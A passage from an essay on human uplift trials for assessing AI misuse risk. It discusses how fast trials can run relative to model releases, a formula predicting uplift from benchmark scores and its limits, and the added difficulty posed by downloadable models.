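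Based on the task models, a simpler first check may be whether the safe task has the same bottleneck as the dangerous one. Two laboratory projects may look alike in most respects, but if only one requires diagnosing an undocumented failure, novices could get stuck on that project and never finish it, even if they can finish the other.

### Whether trials can keep up with releases

An obvious objection to uplift trials is that they are too slow to guide decisions about releasing models. OpenAI decided that it could not rule out a "Critical" level for Astra the night before it told the public, and an eight-week trial could not have informed that decision. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it more than tripled in that time. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks because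 uplift results apply to particular models and soon go out of date.

Trials are also narrow. The Active Site trial tested novices on a few laboratory tasks, so it provides little evidence about experts designing something new or about attacks that need no laboratory.

Running a trial for every release is unrealistic, but many releases don't need one, according to the METR piece. A company that keeps control of a model can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. If the risk needs constant monitoring, researchers could keep recruiting new participants and give them each new model as it appears.

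Trials can also be used to calibrate faster tests. OpenAI similarly plans to rely on evaluations it can repeat quickly, with occasional deeper studies to validate them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula that would predict uplift from benchmark scores,

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \cdots + \beta_n BM_n$$

where each $BM$ is a score and each $\beta$ is a weight estimated from past trials. A developer would run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift exceeded a limit.

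The idea is sensible, but there are far too few past trials to estimate the weights. The nine evaluations in the review produced only nine ratios, from different tasks and scoring methods. The formula also assumes that a given improvement on a benchmark always adds the same amount of uplift. If a bottleneck holds people back, better scores may add almost no uplift for years and then a lot at once. A formula fitted to data from those years would fail to predict the jump.

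Parts of a trial stay useful after the model it tested is obsolete. The steps in an activity change slowly, and so does the share of people who can do each step without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues could use the notebooks from 2025 to estimate what better advice would have achieved, because the trial had recorded where each person failed. If it had reported only how many people finished, its results would have been out of date almost immediately.

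Developers can also act without waiting for a trial. Anthropic no longer tries to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong overall argument that the risk is low. A trial from the previous year can support that argument if the developer explains what has changed since.

None of these replies works well for models that anyone can download. Their developers cannot add safeguards later or take the model back, so a trial that finishes after the release can only measure the damage. The trial would have to come before the release, even if that meant a delay of months.
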